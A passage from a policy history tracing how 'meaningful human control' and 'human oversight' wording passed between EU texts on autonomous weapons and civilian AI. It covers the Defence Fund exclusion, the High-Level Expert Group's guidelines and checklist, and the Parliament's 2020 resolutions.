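| Control over what | "the engagement decisions" | "the critical functions of selecting and attacking" | "selection and engagement decisions" |
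| Against whom or what | Not specified | "individual targets" | "humans" |

The Commission had only wanted the eligibility of such weapons to depend on developments in international law. The Geneva talks have produced no binding rule, so the Commission's version would not have excluded any of them so far.

The Parliament's first amendment repeats its September 2018 definition word for word. This repetition and the Greens' citation of Article 36 make the clause one of the best-documented cases of a campaign phrase entering EU law. According to Greens/EFA's *Deal on EU fund a worrying gift to defence industry*, negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on the exclusion in February 2019. The Greens were unhappy with the rest of the deal, which they said left room for spending on white phosphorus and depleted uranium ammunition without parliamentary scrutiny. When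 the Parliament voted on the fund that April, the Greens traced the exclusion to the September 2018 resolution in Greens/EFA's *European Defence Fund boost for the defence industry with no Parliamentary scrutiny* (2019).

Santopinto adds that members forced "meaningful" on the Council, which would have preferred "sufficient". This is plausible, but he offers little evidence. He quotes "sufficient" only from a 2020 statement by Josep Borrell, Mogherini's successor, who asked for "sufficient human supervision" more than a year after the deal.

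All 27 member states voted for the regulation. Turek calls it the first legally binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons, and points out that some of the same governments had opposed "meaningful human control" in Geneva. She also infers that EU lawmakers thought existing international law inadequate, since otherwise the ban on funding illegal weapons would have been enough. But they may have added the sentence only as a precaution. The regulation is dated 29 April 2021, eight days after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Anyone working on the civilian rules could have found in it wording from the weapons debate that every member state had accepted.

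### What the exclusion leaves open

The final wording is weaker than the Parliament's first version in two ways. The words "the possibility for" mean that a weapon may qualify if a person could control it, even if armies would normally run it without human control. This is defensible because the Commission funds development, and at that stage it can examine only what a design allows, since nobody can yet know how soldiers will use the weapon. But a system with both a supervised and an unsupervised mode would seem to pass.

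The limit to "strikes against humans" also leaves out weapons that attack only radar stations or empty vehicles. It is less clear whether it leaves out weapons that attack tanks with people inside. The Red Cross and several states want a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Turek saw the limit as significant because some EU governments that had called special rules on targeting people unnecessary or unworkable accepted one in the fund's regulation.

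Santopinto objects mainly to the word "control". Because the law requires only control, he argues, a manufacturer may use EU money to build a machine able to choose to kill, as long as a supervisor can watch and intervene, even if the supervisor stays passive. He argues that requiring a human decision before each strike would prevent this use of EU money.

Whether he is right depends on what "meaningful" means. Under Article 36's list, a human must decide to start an attack, which largely closes the gap he describes. The EPP's definition leaves the gap in place, because the ability to end an engagement is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account would not require a decision for every attack either. The regulation does not settle the matter, because Article 2 defines 24 terms but not "meaningful human control". It defines "control" only as decisive influence over a company, for the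 rules on foreign ownership.

In writing the exception for countermeasures, lawmakers probably had in mind air defence, where reaction times are short and the target is usually a missile. Santopinto objects that such systems can also shoot down crewed aircraft, and that Russia reportedly used the S-300, a ground-to-air system, against targets on the ground in Ukraine. He found no sign that the fund had paid for autonomous lethal technology by April 2024, but he argues that the law would not clearly prevent it.

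### Who checks the projects

Applicants for the fund begin with an ethics self-assessment. Under Article 7, the Commission uses it to screen each proposal with help from independent experts. The Commission looks more closely at proposals that raise serious ethical issues and must reject those it finds ethically unacceptable. Conditions for sensitive work go into the funding agreement.

In its guide for applicants, which Turek describes, the Commission asks which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous and whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. For systems that support human decisions, applicants must explain how people will "maintain meaningful control" over the most important parts of the process. The guide also lists principles for military AI, beginning with "human agency and oversight", a heading from the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines for civilian AI. By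 2021, then, the Commission was using civilian vocabulary to assess weapons.

It is hard to establish how strictly officials apply these requirements. ENAAT (2025), a network of groups opposed to the arms trade, called the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise" and noted that members of the Parliament and the European Ombudsman had complained about a lack of transparency. ENAAT did not identify a funded project that broke the rule on autonomous weapons. Turek, who views the regulation much more favourably, recommended that the fund's officials explain in international discussions how they apply the test of meaningful human control.

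### The exclusion in later funding laws

The EU amended the defence fund regulation in 2024 and again in December 2025, when it opened the fund to Ukraine, but neither amendment changed the exclusion. According to Santopinto, the EU appears to keep the fund's money away from LAWS but has not firmly committed itself to doing so. He takes the same view of two other programmes, EDIRPA for joint arms purchases and ASAP for ammunition.

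The newest case is AGILE, a €115 million programme for small defence companies that is due to run in 2027. The Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) records that the Commission proposed it on 26 March 2026. In June, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States adopt EU Council mandate to negotiate with European Parliament*, member states added a differently worded exclusion for lethal autonomous systems that operate outside a responsible human chain. The exclusion resembles France's position in UN submissions, which would prohibit weapons outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

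Negotiators restored the older formula. The final compromise, attached to the Council of the European Union's *Letter to the Chairs of the European Parliament's SEDE and ITRE Committees* (2026), adds a recital 20a. Most of this recital comes almost verbatim from the defence fund's recital 10, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*. The new recital repeats the whole phrase about meaningful human control, with the same two exceptions.

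The negotiators kept the 2021 wording but asked officials to apply it faster. Recital 20a adds that the Commission should make sure the requirement does not place an undue burden on applicants, and that evaluating it "should not cause delays". Another recital would let the Commission make awards after a preliminary eligibility check, relying where appropriate on applicants' own declarations, though it could pay nothing until it had completed the final evaluation. Eunews (2026) reported in July that the Parliament and the Council still had to approve the agreement formally. By 7 November the legislative tracker BILL listed the programme as adopted.

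The Parliament has repeated its demand for a treaty, though not always in the words of its 2018 resolution. In February 2022 it insisted on negotiations for an instrument to prohibit "fully autonomous weapons" (quoted in Turek), the term it had used in 2014. It also cited the 2018 resolution in one of its 2020 texts on AI.

### How far the member states agree

In 2018 governments disagreed about whether to have a treaty and about what control meant. Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018) compared their positions. Austria, with Brazil and Chile, wanted a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions. France and Germany proposed a political declaration, which Germany saw as a first step and France as the end of the process. Italy thought existing rules could address the concerns, and Ireland called treaty negotiations premature.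 The Netherlands accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" but, by the campaign's account, thought good programming before deployment was enough. The difference between the Austrian and Dutch positions strongly supports UNIDIR's point that governments could endorse the phrase and mean different things by it.

France and Germany have since moved closer to a treaty. Gerald Mako's survey *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes the model they have promoted since 2021. It would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and regulate all other weapons with autonomous functions. In September 2025, they and 37 other states declared in Geneva that the draft text was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

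EU member states still differ over how much human control is enough. Germany wants humans to keep control at all times, to a degree that depends on the weapon and the situation. France speaks of "sufficient" human control over "partially autonomous" systems and holds that policies and measures throughout a weapon's life can provide it. The Netherlands and various Nordic, Baltic, central and eastern European states also prefer flexible wording and existing law to a rigid definition. Mako says the EU as a whole shares a commitment to "meaningful human control", but by this he means that humans decide on lethal force, control the weapons and remain accountable, which is Mogherini's second point from 2018. Germany, France and the Netherlands all voted for the defence fund regulation in 2021, so each has accepted the phrase in EU law while keeping its own view of how much control the phrase requires.

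## The High-Level Expert Group and "human agency and oversight", 2018 to 2020

While the Parliament was working "meaningful human control" into the rules of the European Defence Fund, the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) was writing ethics guidelines for AI in general. It published a draft on 18 December 2018, a final version on 8 April 2019 and a checklist in July 2020. The draft used that phrase once, in a passage on weapons, and the group cut the sentence containing it from the final version. For AI in general, the group asked for "human oversight", a requirement it drew mostly from sources outside the weapons debate.

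### Fifty-two experts and nine months

The Commission published its call for experts on 9 March 2018, the date on the EGE's statement, and set up the group in June. It wanted the group to write voluntary guidelines for people who build and use AI, and recommendations on policy and investment for governments and EU institutions. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), by the lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, is the fullest account of the work. The 52 members came from 28 countries. They had six months to write a draft and three more to revise it, and many of them criticised this timetable.

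The Commission wanted companies in the group because companies would have to apply the guidelines. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 members from firms such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 from industry if lobbying associations are included. They also counted four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, thought industry dominated the group. She also found it remarkable that the group had no academic expert on data protection.

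A few members had links to the weapons debate. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which funded Roff and Moyes's work on meaningful human control. Aimee van Wynsberghe worked at TU Delft, as did Jeroen van den Hoven, the EGE's rapporteur. Catelijne Muller had written the EESC opinion that backed a ban on autonomous weapons. Any of them could have brought the weapons papers to the group's attention, but the published texts contain no evidence that they did.

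### What came from the EGE

The EGE's influence on the group is well documented. Smuha recounts that an EGE representative presented its statement at the group's first meeting, in June 2018, and calls it the group's first theoretical input. The European Commission wrote in its April 2019 communication, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168*, that the guidelines build in particular on the work of the EGE and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, which also had a member in the group.

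The EGE's ideas had changed by the time they reached the guidelines, however. According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the AI4People project had surveyed the EGE's nine principles together with 36 others and condensed them into four: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. AI4People then added a fifth, "explicability", meaning that people should be able to understand an AI system and hold someone accountable for it. The HLEG adopted all five and cited AI4People. The AI4People paper's first author, Luciano Floridi, and his co-authors Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi were also members of the HLEG.

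The first four principles come from medical ethics, and the Parliament had used the same four in its robotics charter of 2017. Medical ethics is largely about protecting the patient, whom others act on, while the weapons debate was mostly about the operators and commanders who act. The EGE had derived a duty of "control over and knowledge about" AI systems from its principle of autonomy, but in the HLEG's draft, autonomy mainly means freedom from subordination to AI systems or coercion by them. Under the draft, consumers and users should have a right to decide whether to be subject to AI decisions, to know when they are dealing with AI, to opt out and to withdraw.

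The draft kept part of the EGE's argument about responsibility. The group wrote that AI must not undermine the need for human responsibility, and that systems should be in place to ensure accountability. But it did not repeat the EGE's claim that people can be morally responsible only if they have meaningful human control, or the EGE's footnote to Article 36. A reader of the draft's five principles would have had no reason to connect them with weapons.

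### "Governance of AI Autonomy"

The draft lists ten requirements in alphabetical order. The fourth is "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)". The group wrote that the right approach depends on the system, its area of use, its effect on people and its level of autonomy. Other things being equal, a more autonomous system needs more extensive testing and stricter governance. Where a system makes or suggests decisions about people, good governance may mean more or earlier human intervention, depending on how strongly the system affects society.

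The EGE had argued that no machine can be autonomous in the philosophical sense, but the HLEG was less reluctant to describe machines as autonomous. A footnote in the draft sorts AI systems into five levels of autonomy, from programs that only react to a stimulus to machines that would have to understand the rules and conventions of their surroundings. The scale is based on how a system works internally, whereas Human Rights Watch had sorted weapons by what a person does, so two systems on the same level could have very different human supervision.

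In the footnote, the group held the developer responsible at the first two levels but named no one for the other three. Philosophers had worried most about a responsibility gap for more advanced machines, which learn from data and choose their own plans. For the highest level, the group wrote only that some legal framework and international conventions seemed necessary.

Under a more practical rule in the draft, users of an AI system, particularly at work, should be allowed to depart from its recommendations. This would help a caseworker who thinks the system has misjudged a benefits claimant, provided the caseworker has the time and confidence to disagree. The group also asked for "due process by design", meaning that people could have a human review an AI system's decision or hear an appeal against it. That protection is for the claimant and appears in the draft's chapter on fundamental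 rights, well away from the oversight requirement.

The draft ends with a list of trial questions for companies. Those under "governing AI autonomy" cover whether people can take control at each stage if necessary, who in the organisation verifies that systems remain under human responsibility, and whether there is a "stop button" for systems that learn by themselves or make decisions autonomously. The last question has several possible civilian sources, including the Parliament's 2017 kill switch.

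### How the requirement changed by April

More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* describes the final guidelines as having "a more streamlined conceptual framework". The group reduced the ten requirements to seven and put "human agency and oversight" first. This new requirement combines the draft's section on governing AI autonomy with its section on respect for human autonomy, which covered manipulative "nudging" and users' own preferences. According to Smuha, the requirement has three parts: fundamental rights, human agency and human oversight.

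PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* quotes the opening sentence, which is that AI systems "should support human autonomy and decision-making". "Autonomy" now refers to people, as the EGE had wanted, and the heading no longer includes "AI autonomy". The EGE may have influenced this, but the group could easily have changed the heading just to make it clearer.

The rule on testing changed in a similar way. The draft tied stricter governance to how autonomous the machine was, while the final guidelines tie it to how little oversight a person can exercise. The new version is better because even a simple program can be hard to oversee if it makes thousands of decisions an hour or if nobody on duty understands it. Moyes had made a comparable point about weapons with his rule of thumb about area and time.

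Under the HLEG's rule, however, testing can make up for missing oversight, so a well-tested system may run with very little. Campaigners had resisted this substitution for weapons, although the Dutch government came close to accepting it. It is easier to defend for a spam filter than for a missile, because the filter's mistakes are simple to correct. The guidelines cover both trivial and serious uses of AI, and the HLEG let companies judge how much oversight each use needs.

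The word "meaningful" did not disappear altogether. Under the principle of human autonomy, the final guidelines ask that the division of tasks between people and AI leave "meaningful opportunity for human choice". The phrase is about whether people still have real choices when they work with machines, so it is closer to Muller's concern for workers' autonomy in the EESC opinion than to anything said about targets in Geneva.

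### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The draft contains none of the loop terms. The final guidelines name three approaches an organisation may use to achieve oversight, and these have become the best-known part of the requirement. The law firm Kramer Levin's summary, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, treats them as different degrees of oversight.

A human in the loop can intervene "in every decision cycle of the system", though the group added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. A human on the loop can intervene "during the design cycle of the system" and monitor its operation. A human in command, the term Muller had used for the EESC, can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can "decide when and how to use the system in any particular situation". This may include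 deciding not to use the system, deciding how much discretion people keep while using it, or making sure that somebody can override its decisions.

| | Human Rights Watch on weapons, 2012 | High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command | A person can intervene in every decision cycle |
| On the loop | The weapon acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it | People can intervene while designing the system and monitor it in operation |
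| Out of the loop | The weapon acts with no human input or interaction | No such category |
| In command | No such category | People oversee the system's overall activity and decide when and how to use it |

The two shared terms are weaker in the civilian version. Human Rights Watch's "in the loop" requires a person to give a command each time, while the HLEG's requires only that a person be able to intervene in each decision. A bank could meet the HLEG's definition with a program that rejects loan applications by itself, as long as an employee can change each result before it goes out, even if the employee never checks any of them.

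The HLEG's definition of "on the loop" is odder because it puts human intervention in the design phase and leaves only monitoring for when the system is in use. In the weapons debate, the supervisor was there to override the machine while it was running. The HLEG puts the power to override under "in command" instead. The group probably did not intend a supervisor who can watch but not act, since the Commission, companies and researchers have generally read the term in the older sense. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), for example, describes people on the loop as supervisors who intervene when necessary. Still, a company that followed the HLEG's wording literally could say a system had a human on the loop even if nobody could correct a decision in time.

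The HLEG's list omits "out of the loop" because it covers ways to achieve oversight, and a system with no human involvement does not achieve it. Human Rights Watch needed the term because it was classifying weapons to say which ones governments should ban, and the worst class needed a name. Researchers who want to describe every arrangement still need this fourth term, and *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* includes it alongside the other three.

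But "in command" includes some arrangements previously described as "out of the loop". Suppose the bank's managers use the loan program only for amounts below €1,000 and review its overall results every quarter, and no employee sees individual applications. The managers may be in command under the 2019 definition, although the human is out of the loop in the vocabulary of 2012. This could be sensible for small loans. Applied to weapons, it would allow a commander to release a machine into an area for a day and let it choose its targets, which Article 36 coined its phrase to prevent. The HLEG's definition also does not mention understanding, whereas even Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who did not insist on a person near each decision, required somebody to understand what the system can do.

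### Data protection, fundamental rights and the weapons debate

The clearest borrowing in the requirement comes from data protection law. The final guidelines describe "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" as key to human agency when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An online guide, *Human Agency and Oversight*, repeats the passage. The wording is almost unchanged from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the idea has been in EU law since 1995. The phrase is much longer and more distinctive than "human control", so its source is not in doubt. The group borrowed it despite having no data protection academic among its members, an absence Pachl had noticed.

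The right also shows how far the requirement had moved from weapons, because it belongs to the person affected by the decision. A loan applicant can use it to insist on a human decision, but nobody ever proposed that a person targeted by a weapon could ask for a human to review the strike. Article 36 protected such people indirectly, by placing duties on the operator. Data protection law gives the affected person a claim of their own, though only after the decision and only if they know that a machine made it.

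Another part of the requirement concerns fundamental rights. According to Klöver and Fanta, the guidelines require an assessment of whether and how a technology would affect rights such as freedom of expression before anyone develops it. The draft had already taken its principles from the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. After critics complained that the draft confused ethics with law, the group asked a small "legal task force" to separate the two. That work may have helped bring the GDPR's wording into the requirement, although Smuha does not make this connection.

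The evidence for a source in the weapons debate is weaker. "In the loop" and "on the loop" match two of Human Rights Watch's terms, but engineers had used such language earlier and the HLEG changed both definitions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* traces the terms to technical papers without relying on the weapons debate. The one unusual term, "in command", came into European policy through the EESC, and Muller was a member of both the EESC and the HLEG. The stop button has civilian precedents. That leaves the general idea that a person should be able to intervene, which the EGE had expressed in terms taken partly from the weapons debate. The HLEG knew the EGE's statement well, so some influence is likely, but every sentence of the requirement can be explained without it.

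### Autonomous weapons in the draft and the final text

The draft's passage on weapons appears in a list of "critical concerns", under the heading "Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)", and cites the Parliament's resolution of 12 September 2018 by its file number. The High-Level Expert Group on AI described LAWS as weapons that can lack "meaningful human control" over their critical functions, taking almost all of its wording from the Parliament's definition. It also copied the resolution's account of the range of such weapons, from selective missiles to learning machines.

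The group warned of an uncontrollable arms race and of military settings in which people give up almost all control. It insisted that human beings must remain responsible for all casualties, but it also said that lethal autonomous weapon systems can reduce collateral damage, for example by selectively saving children. It ended by declaring that it "stands with, and looks to support" the Parliament's resolution.

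This borrowing is as certain as any in the European texts, because the group cited its source, copied its wording and explicitly endorsed it. But the group kept the borrowed passage on weapons separate from the oversight requirement, as the EESC had kept its weapons ban separate from "human-in-command". The requirement begins a few pages later and does not refer back to the weapons passage. The group evidently knew the phrase "meaningful human control" but did not apply it to hospitals, banks or employers, although the EGE had done so nine months earlier in the statement that was the HLEG's starting point.

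In April, the group shortened the passage on autonomous weapons but kept its concern about them. It removed the opening sentence with "meaningful human control", the sentence on responsibility for casualties, and the claim about saving children. It kept the reference to an arms race and its support for the resolution of September 2018. Legal Futures, a British news site for lawyers, reported LAWS as the last of the guidelines' examples of risk and quoted the words about machines that decide whom to fight "without human intervention".

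The group may have dropped the sentence without rejecting the idea. It still supported the Parliament's resolution, which centred on meaningful human control, and so supported the treaty banning LAWS that the Parliament had requested. The editors may only have wanted a shorter text. But the final guidelines circulated far more widely than the draft, and their readers would find the phrase only by following the footnote to the resolution.

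### The dispute over red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, told Klöver and Fanta how the list of concerns came about. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, originally had the task of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They organised workshops and settled on several areas:

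- research on autonomous weapons
- scoring citizens, as in China
- automatic identification of people by facial recognition
- AI systems that conceal what they are

According to Metzinger, the industry members then successfully pressed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. "Non-negotiable" was also removed. Instead of prohibitions, the guidelines set out concerns, and tensions between principles that organisations should weigh and document.

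The published draft supports part of this account. Its list of critical concerns includes all four of Metzinger and Bergmann's areas, but neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the text. The terms must therefore have been removed before the draft was published on 18 December 2018. The group also acknowledged in the draft that its members had not agreed on how serious the concerns were, and that it might shorten or change the list.

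It is harder to establish who removed the terms. Pachl supported Metzinger's account and said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby DigitalEurope, had made sure "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to the two journalists. Pachl and Metzinger were members with different employers and interests who told much the same story, which makes it credible, but both had lost the argument.

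Smuha described the group differently, without naming Metzinger. The group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so in her view no category of members could impose its opinions on the others. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. She added that on some of the most controversial points, members often did not divide along the lines of industry, academia and civil society.

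Klöver and Fanta reported that the draft guidelines had a section on long-term risks, including machines that might become conscious or improve themselves beyond human control. Metzinger wanted to keep it, but Dignum and Floridi, both academics, threatened to leave the group if it stayed. The final guidelines mention these risks only in a footnote. Smuha recalled that the members argued about the subject until the last hour of their last meeting.

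The argument from consensus is weaker for red lines, because a consensus rule that prevents a minority from imposing a sentence also allows it to keep one out. Russia could not write the Geneva texts on autonomous weapons alone, but it could stop a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The HLEG's rules provided for a vote if consensus failed, but its members faced a deadline and wanted a text that everybody would sign. Industry supplied half of the members and could block a list of bans without dictating the guidelines.

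Metzinger also said that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles, but Smuha's article shows that this goes too far. The final guidelines state that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be balanced against other interests. Under the guidelines, an organisation that can find no ethically acceptable trade-off should not go ahead with the system in that form. But each organisation decides for itself when it has reached that point, whereas a red line against autonomous weapons would have ruled them out for everybody.

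The change probably weakened the text on weapons less than the text on the other three areas. Weapons became a "concern" like the rest, but the group also endorsed a Parliament resolution that called for a ban. It had no comparable text to endorse on facial recognition or covert AI. Metzinger and Bergmann's version would have been stricter in one respect, because it covered research on autonomous weapons as well as their use.

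Metzinger still signed the guidelines. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the result "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best text of its kind in the world. He used "ethics washing" to mean ethics debates that companies cultivate to delay laws, and he wanted the next Commission to draw the red lines. Access Now, a digital rights group that had a member in the HLEG, made the same request in *Algorithmic accountability*.

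Smuha thought it was misdirected to criticize the guidelines for being voluntary, because the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines and expert groups cannot make law. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and nobody had declared a pause on new ones. Molavi Vasse'i (2019), in *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, replied to her in the same journal that November, with a subtitle calling the guidelines a "procrastination" of effective law enforcement. In 2020, after the Commission had published its White Paper on AI, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh asked in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* whether the group's ethicists had served only as a fig leaf. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher in Vienna, had also been a member of the group.

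### From recommendations to a checklist

The group's second document, the *Policy and Investment Recommendations*, appeared on 26 June 2019. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had disagreed over red lines, shared responsibility for drafting the proposals on regulation. According to Smuha, the group called on EU institutions to explore binding rules for the critical concerns in its guidelines. Those concerns included autonomous weapons, so the call covered them, even though national governments largely control defence policy in the EU.

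The members also wanted the institutions to consider making some of the guidelines' requirements compulsory for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. They mentioned traceability, auditability and "ex-ante oversight", which probably meant examining a system before its release. This is easy to confuse with a person monitoring the system in use, which is also called "oversight". Smuha read the proposal as a way of turning the guidelines' requirements into law, barely three months after the group had published them as voluntary advice.

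Meanwhile companies were testing the guidelines' list of questions. The group had planned to test it before publication on four cases, none of them military: medical diagnosis and treatment, automated driving, insurance premiums, and profiling by law enforcement. It ran out of time, so the Commission agreed to a trial phase instead, from 26 June to 1 December 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) records that the group then presented its final Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) in July 2020, as a document and a prototype web tool.

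The trial version of April 2019 had asked companies to identify the "human in control" and to describe the moments and tools for intervention. These were good questions because a company could answer them only by naming a person and saying what that person could do and when. Article 36 had wanted similar detail from the British government in 2013.

ALTAI's section on oversight is more like a form to fill in. A company marks whether its system learns by itself or acts autonomously, and whether a human is in the loop, on the loop or in command. It then states whether the people overseeing the system have had specific training in oversight, whether it can detect and respond to harmful effects, and whether there is a stop button or another procedure to abort an operation safely. A self-learning or autonomous system should have additional oversight measures. Elsewhere the list has questions about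 users who rely too much on a system, as Riek and Howard had feared drivers would.

The question about training improves on the draft, which included only a general question about whether people had the skills to take responsibility. It would identify some supervisors who are formally in the loop but do not understand the system, but it would miss a trained supervisor who has two seconds for each decision, because the oversight questions set no minimum for the time or information a person needs. The company also assesses its own answers, and no authority checks them.

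The three approaches have stayed in use since the arguments about who wrote them ended. In May 2026, the Spanish government's open data portal used them to explain how people and machines might share responsibility for decisions (datos.gob.es, 2026).

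## The Parliament's resolutions of October 2020 and January 2021

The High-Level Expert Group (HLEG) left companies to assess their own oversight. In October 2020, three months after the group presented its checklist, the European Parliament asked the Commission for a law under which public authorities would make that assessment, and attached a draft. In January 2021 it adopted a second resolution, on military AI and on AI in courts, hospitals and public offices. Both resolutions applied one idea of human control to weapons and civilian systems, which the EESC and the HLEG had not done. The first passed by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, and the second by 364 to 274, with 52 abstentions.

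### A draft law with two duties

Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist, drafted the Legal Affairs Committee's request, and seven other committees sent opinions. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), the version sent to the full Parliament, cites the 2017 resolution on robotics, the 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons and the HLEG's guidelines, but not the EGE's 2018 statement, which had already applied "meaningful human control" to AI in general. The committee called the HLEG's principles a good starting point but did not believe that guidance could make developers and users act fairly.

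García del Blanco seems to have been thinking mainly of civilian life. His explanatory statement begins with a conversation from the film *Blade Runner* and refers to Asimov's novels. In it, he worries about jobs, discrimination and public decisions that depend on obscure formulas, but does not mention weapons.

Article 7 of the draft regulation requires high-risk technologies to be developed and used in a way that "guarantees full human oversight at any time". It also requires that they allow "full human control to be regained when needed", including by "altering or halting" them.

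The word "regained" implies that a system may run for a while without anyone controlling it, as long as someone oversees it constantly and control can be recovered. This is close to what Human Rights Watch called a human on the loop, an operator who watches the system and can override it. The draft does not define "full", and it is hard to see how a bank could guarantee full oversight of a program that scores thousands of applications an hour.

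A recital goes further, stating that decisions "made or informed by" AI should remain subject to "meaningful human review, judgment, intervention and control". "Informed by" would cover a loan officer's decision even if the officer merely read an AI score first, whereas the GDPR's rule covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The recital adds that, however complex a system is, its user should at least be able to shut it down safely, alter or halt it, or return it to an earlier working state. The last option probably comes from the reversibility rule in the Parliament's own 2017 robotics charter. Article 7, which creates the duties, does not repeat the word "meaningful".

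### Weapons on the high-risk list

The draft's annex lists "defence and security" as one of eight high-risk sectors, alongside employment and healthcare. Its list of high-risk uses includes "autonomous military systems" as well as traffic management and energy production. The article on scope makes no exception for armed forces, so the same two duties, in the same words, would have applied to an autonomous weapon and a program for sorting job applications.

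After the EGE had extended a principle from weapons to civilian AI, the Legal Affairs Committee extended a civilian law to weapons, and some of its provisions suit them poorly. Another recital says that AI should "in no way purposefully cause" injury or harm of any kind to individuals, which is a reasonable requirement for recruitment software but one that a missile used as intended cannot meet. Article 13 would give people a right to seek redress if a high-risk system injured them in breach of EU law. A national supervisory authority would assess each high-risk system and, if satisfied, issue a "European certificate of ethical compliance", presumably for weapons too.

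Somebody seems to have added the military entries to the annex without rereading the rest of the draft. Governments would hardly have accepted the result, since they regard defence as their own responsibility and the draft was based on the treaty article for the EU's internal market.

Article 7 would also have been a fairly weak rule for weapons. A drone that picks its own targets while an officer watches and can call it off would arguably satisfy both of its duties. Yet elsewhere in the same resolution, in a passage that came from a different committee, the Parliament called for an international ban on weapons that do not respect "the human-in-the-loop principle".

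### What the foreign affairs committee supplied

Urmas Paet, a liberal and former foreign minister of Estonia, wrote the opinion of the Committee on Foreign Affairs. The committee adopted it on 22 June 2020 by 60 votes to 7, with 2 abstentions. Michael Gahler of the EPP and Reinhard Bütikofer of the Greens, whose groups had tabled very different drafts on autonomous weapons in 2018, both voted for it.

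García del Blanco's committee relied almost entirely on the opinion of Paet's committee for its text on defence. All fifteen paragraphs of the resolution's section on security and defence have a source in that opinion, and most follow it nearly word for word. The exact phrase "meaningful human control" appears in the body of the resolution only in paragraphs that Paet's committee supplied.

For civilian decisions, the resolution combines "meaningful" with other nouns. It says states should let technology replace decisions by public authorities only if "meaningful human intervention and review is possible or systematic" where fundamental liberties are at stake. These are very different standards, since "possible" requires only that an official be able to step in, while "systematic" requires that one always does. The rule for courts is clearer. AI should never replace humans in issuing judgments,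 and decisions on bail or probation "must always involve meaningful assessment and human judgement". The same sentence covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", which is again the language of data protection law. The October resolution therefore uses two vocabularies, each largely explained by the field it came from.

The call for a ban combines wording from several earlier texts. The description of weapons "enabling strikes to be carried out" without "human intervention" comes from the Parliament's 2014 resolution on drones. Paet's committee replaced "human intervention" with the 2018 wording, "meaningful human control", added the human-in-the-loop principle, and cited the AI researchers' open letter of 2015. It also welcomed the exclusion of autonomous weapons from the European Defence Fund, but its quotation stops just before "against humans", the words that limit the exclusion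 in the final regulation.

Some of the borrowing went from civilian AI to weapons. Paet's committee wanted military leaders to keep control of AI systems in line with three principles: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. The first two terms were already common in the weapons debate, but the third came from the EESC's opinion on civilian AI, and the HLEG had put all three together. The committee welcomed the HLEG's guidelines, which almost certainly influenced its choice of principles.

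The three approaches borrowed from the HLEG do not work well for weapons. The HLEG had offered them for organisations to choose from. If commanders may choose too, a general who decides when to release a weapon and then leaves it alone could claim to be in command. If they must follow all three, the strictest one makes the others nearly redundant. The ban a few paragraphs earlier mentions only the human in the loop.

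Another source was the US Defense Department, which in February 2020 adopted five principles requiring military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Four months later, Paet's committee used the same five adjectives in the same order in its recommendations, without crediting the Pentagon. The Pentagon had explained "governable" partly as the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. The committee asked that humans be able to "detect and disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that leave their assigned mission or take "any escalatory or unintended action". The Legal Affairs Committee cut the five adjectives but kept the sentence on deactivation.

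The kill switch in the Parliament's 2017 licence for robot designers came from Riek and Howard's code of ethics for human-robot interaction, while the 2020 off-switch provision for military AI shares its wording with the Pentagon's principles. Heather Roff worked on the project behind those principles, but the shared wording does not include "meaningful human control", so it is no evidence that her idea reached the Parliament with it.

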